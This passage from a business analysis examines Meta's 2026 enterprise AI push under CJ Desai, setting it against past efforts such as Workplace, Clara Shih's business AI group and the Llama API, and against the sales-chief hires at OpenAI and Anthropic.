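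Desai depends on at least five colleagues:

| What Desai needs | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| AI models | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer |
| Working data centers | Dave Brown, succeeding Janardhan |
| Computing capacity for later years | Daniel Gross, as of January 2026 |
| Relations with large advertisers | Nicola Mendelsohn, head of the Global Business Group |
| Advertising products | Andrew Bocking, as of November 2025 |

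Wang matters most, because the underlying model limits how good a coding agent or an API can be. If Muse Code keeps misreading a customer's old payroll programs, Desai can improve the tools around the model, but he would need Wang's researchers to improve the model itself.

Brown's promotion probably helps Desai. Brown spent nearly 19 years at Amazon, where outside companies paid for the computers he worked on and complained when they failed. Janardhan had built Meta's systems mainly for Meta's own apps. In the memo announcing his departure, Janardhan praised Brown's experience of running "dependable infrastructure for a wide range of demanding workloads", which a business customer such as a bank would likely want. Meta has not said publicly whether Brown or Desai would be in charge if it rented out plain computing capacity.

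When Zuckerberg set up the program, Fortune (2026) reported that Gross's job was to work out how much computing power Meta would need years ahead, where to build it, and how to secure the chips and energy. These forecasts depend on an estimate of what outside customers will buy. Desai is the obvious person to supply that estimate, though he has few orders to base it on.

Mendelsohn has led the Global Business Group since 2023, when she took over half the job of Marne Levine, the departing chief business officer (Hinchliffe and Crowley, 2023, *Marne Levine’s exit costs Meta another female leader*). Her staff already know the marketing departments of most large consumer companies and could introduce Desai's salespeople to those companies' technology departments. But they will have little reason to do so if Meta rewards them only for selling advertisements. Companies usually solve this by giving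 both sales teams credit for the same sale, and Meta has not disclosed whether it will.

Two of Desai's new colleagues, Dave Wehner and Janardhan, announced their departures within seven weeks of his hiring. Wehner, the chief strategy officer, confirmed in early November that he was leaving to become finance chief of Fireworks, according to 凤凰网's *Meta重大人事变动！扎克伯格的首席战略官也走了* (2026). Fireworks is a start-up that runs AI models for other companies' programs, so it competes with the Muse API. Wehner's move may not mean much, since he had been at Meta for 14 years. Janardhan's departure affects Desai more directly, because any understanding they had reached about computing capacity will need Brown's agreement too.

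After a year of telling managers to write code, Meta had also begun asking some engineers in an important AI division whether they would like to lead teams again, according to Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*. More managers would suit an enterprise business, because large customers want to know who is responsible for fixing a broken product.

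### Workplace

Meta, then called Facebook, opened Workplace to companies in October 2016. It looked much like Facebook, with a news feed, groups and chat, but only a company's own staff could see what they posted. A supermarket could use it to send a new work schedule to cashiers who had no company email. Julien Codorniou, who had come to Facebook from Microsoft, ran Workplace for about its first five years and rose to vice president.

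Workplace's customers included Walmart and Starbucks, and it had 7 million paying users by May 2021. At $4 a month each, the list price of its main paid plan, they would have brought in about $336 million a year. (Large customers probably negotiated discounts, while some paid for a more expensive plan.) That would have been more than a third of the annual revenue of Slack, a similar service that Salesforce bought in 2021 for about $27.7 billion, but only about 0.3% of Facebook's revenue that year.

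In May 2024 Meta announced that it would close Workplace to concentrate on AI and the metaverse, its term for shared virtual worlds. Workplace faced strong competition, especially from Microsoft Teams, which many companies already had through their Office subscriptions. Even so, a software company with 7 million paying users would normally have kept the business going or sold it, but the engineers were more valuable to Meta on other projects.

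When Meta closed Workplace, it gave customers more than 15 months of normal use and another nine to read and download their old posts. It also recommended a replacement owned by Zoom. A retailer with 50,000 staff on Workplace still had to choose a new service, move its records and retrain everyone, and the managers who had recommended Workplace had to explain that choice.

Those managers may still be buying software. Access to Workplace was due to end completely on 31 May 2026, three days before Meta presented Meta Business Agent to the press. In September, the menu on Meta's page announcing Meta Enterprise Platform still linked to Workplace.

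In early 2026, Meta closed Horizon Workrooms, its app for virtual reality meetings, and stopped selling headsets specifically for business use. This was its second withdrawal from a business market in two years, which could concern cautious buyers.

### Clara Shih's business AI group

The closest precedent for Desai's appointment is Meta's hiring of Clara Shih from Salesforce in November 2024 to start a business AI group. Shih had founded a software company and then run Salesforce's AI business. Her work there covered products, applied research and go-to-market for Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agents, according to her Milken Institute biography. Like Desai, she was meant to turn Meta's AI into products for businesses, but she arrived with more direct experience of selling AI agents.

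Meta gave her a lower rank, vice president. John Hegeman, then head of monetisation, welcomed her in the press. He said the group under her leadership would help "bring that vision to life", in remarks that Verdict repeated from another outlet. This suggests that the group belonged to his part of the company, which dealt mainly with advertising.

Meta's public case for Shih's group in 2024 was almost the same as the one Desai made in 2026. Shih wanted to make advanced AI "accessible to every business", and Meta could already reach 200 million businesses through its apps, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches business AI division under former Salesforce AI CEO Clara Shih*. The article called the group Meta's first major push of this kind. Eighteen months later, a Reuters report on the launch of Meta Business Agent, carried by BNN Bloomberg, was headlined *Meta enters enterprise AI race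 with new business agent*. Desai also cited Meta's reach among businesses, but that reach was just as impressive in 2024, so it can't by itself explain why the new effort should do better.

Shih left in November 2025, having decided to step back after her father died unexpectedly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Chief Revenue Officer Exits in Broad Leadership Reshuffle* (2025). Her departure therefore does not show that the group was failing, and a higher rank would not have prevented it. The same day, Hegeman, by then chief revenue officer, announced that he was leaving to found a company. Within a year of its launch, the group had lost its leader and the senior executive who had spoken for it. Hegeman's main duties went to Andrew Bocking, who led Meta's advertising product and strategy team, according to LexisNexis' *Meta’s chief revenue officer John Hegeman leaves to launch startup*.

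The work continued without them, and Meta launched Meta Business Agent worldwide about six months later. By July 2026, over a million businesses a week were using it. Meta has published no revenue for the product, so the group's commercial results are unknown. It is also unclear whether the group's staff now work for Desai. If they don't, he is responsible for selling a product that another executive's engineers build.

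### The Llama API

In April 2025, Meta announced the Llama API, a forerunner of the Muse API, at LlamaCon, a conference for AI developers. The Llama API began as a free preview for a limited number of developers.

Developers had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 600 million times by November 2024, by Shih's count, but that figure was a poor guide to what Meta could sell. Because Meta let anyone download the models, Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller companies were already running Llama for paying customers when Meta entered the market. Developers could choose among these providers on price and speed.

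Meta's models were also falling behind. Llama 4, released the same month, disappointed many developers. That summer Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI research under Wang, and in 2026 Meta turned to the Muse models, launched without making them available to download. This gives Desai a model that Amazon can't sell more cheaply, which the Llama API lacked.

Meta announced no separate business for the Llama API and put nobody of Desai's rank in charge of it. The company does not appear to have published the API's customer numbers or revenue, or to have explained publicly why it had so little impact. The best explanation is probably that the models were weak and could be downloaded for free, and a head of sales could not have solved either problem.

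### What a senior outsider could fix

These efforts are too few to establish a pattern. They were also in different markets, with products as unlike as a chat service for cashiers and an API, and each struggled for several reasons. They still help separate the problems that Desai's appointment addresses from those it doesn't.

Desai's rank should help with disputes inside Meta. Shih's group and the Llama API both depended on models and engineers that other executives controlled. Desai depends on them too, but he can appeal to Zuckerberg. He can also recruit more easily, since experienced software executives are more likely to join someone who reports to the chief executive than a small group inside an advertising company. After his years at ServiceNow, he knows what large customers ask for in contracts, security and support. Meta's lack of that knowledge was one reason for Zuckerberg's remark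 about a "somewhat different muscle".

Desai can do much less about the size of Meta's advertising business. Meta closed Workplace, which had millions of paying users, because its revenue was trivial to the company. Even if Desai built a business with revenue of $1 billion a year by the end of 2028, it would make up only about 0.4% of Meta's annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than Workplace's share in 2021. Zuckerberg would have to decide whether to keep giving it engineers and computing power, and a single bad year for advertising might lead him to stop.

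Meta arguably has more reason to keep this business than it had to keep Workplace. It closed Workplace partly to concentrate on AI, which is what Desai is selling. Meta also needs the models for its own apps, so the business is cheaper to keep than Workplace, where most of the spending served only Workplace customers. But Meta was committed enough to the metaverse in 2021 to rename the company after it, and it has since withdrawn its virtual-reality products for businesses.

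Buyers' doubts about Meta's long-term commitment will hurt some of Desai's products more than others. A programmer can easily move from the Muse API to a competitor, so it hardly matters to her whether Meta will still offer it in 2030. A retailer that has connected Meta Business Agent to its stock records, trained its staff and told its customers to order through WhatsApp has far more to lose if Meta closes the product. Desai could offer such customers long contracts that promise two years' notice before any closure. The promise would need Zuckerberg's consent to be credible, and no other executive could overrule him if he later changed his mind, because he controls Meta through his voting shares.

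### Sales chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta's two main rivals in selling AI models to businesses also hired senior people from enterprise software companies, but for revenue and commercial roles. In December 2025 OpenAI appointed Denise Dresser as chief revenue officer. She had been chief executive of Slack for about two years and had spent more than a decade at its parent company, Salesforce, mostly in sales. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had named Paul Smith its first chief commercial officer. Smith came from ServiceNow, where he had run sales and been a colleague of Desai's.

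| Executive | Hired from | New post | Main experience | Business on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Shih | Salesforce | Vice president, Meta | AI products and their sale | New group |
| Paul Smith | ServiceNow | Chief commercial officer, Anthropic | Sales | About $5 billion in annualized revenue |
| Denise Dresser | Slack | Chief revenue officer, OpenAI | Sales | More than a million business customers |
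| CJ Desai | MongoDB | Chief enterprise platform officer, Meta | Products and engineering | Four products, all less than four months old |

A sales chief decides which customers to pursue, how many salespeople to hire and what discounts they may offer. The results show up in signed contracts, often within a few quarters. A head of products and engineering decides what to build and which faults to fix first, and it can take a year or two to learn whether customers renew because of those decisions. The distinction isn't absolute, since Dresser was responsible for Slack's products as chief executive and Desai ran MongoDB's sales force for 11 months.

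OpenAI and Anthropic hired sales chiefs when they already had products that companies were buying. OpenAI's million business customers were paying organisations, unlike most of the million that use Meta Business Agent each week. Meta had little such revenue for a sales chief to expand. Choosing someone who had mainly built products was sensible at that stage, and it fits Desai's description of the job as turning Meta's technology into things companies can deploy. But he will soon need a sales chief like Smith or Dresser working for him.

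Anthropic's revenue is the most useful measure of what such a hire can achieve. The company reported that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August, around the time it hired Smith. By February 2026 it was $14 billion. Revenue therefore grew fivefold before he could have had much effect and a little under threefold in the six months after. He may have helped a great deal with the later growth, because adding $9 billion is harder than adding $4 billion and large contracts need salespeople. It's impossible to tell from these figures how much of that growth came from his work and how much from better models. OpenAI's total revenue is no better as a measure of Dresser's work, since much of it comes from consumers.

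Much of Anthropic's early growth came from programmers who tried its models and coding agent, liked them, and brought them to work. Muse Code could spread the same way without a large sales force. Desai can make it easier to install, safer to use and simpler for employers to pay for. But programmers will compare the code it writes with Claude's, and the quality of Muse Code's output depends largely on Wang.
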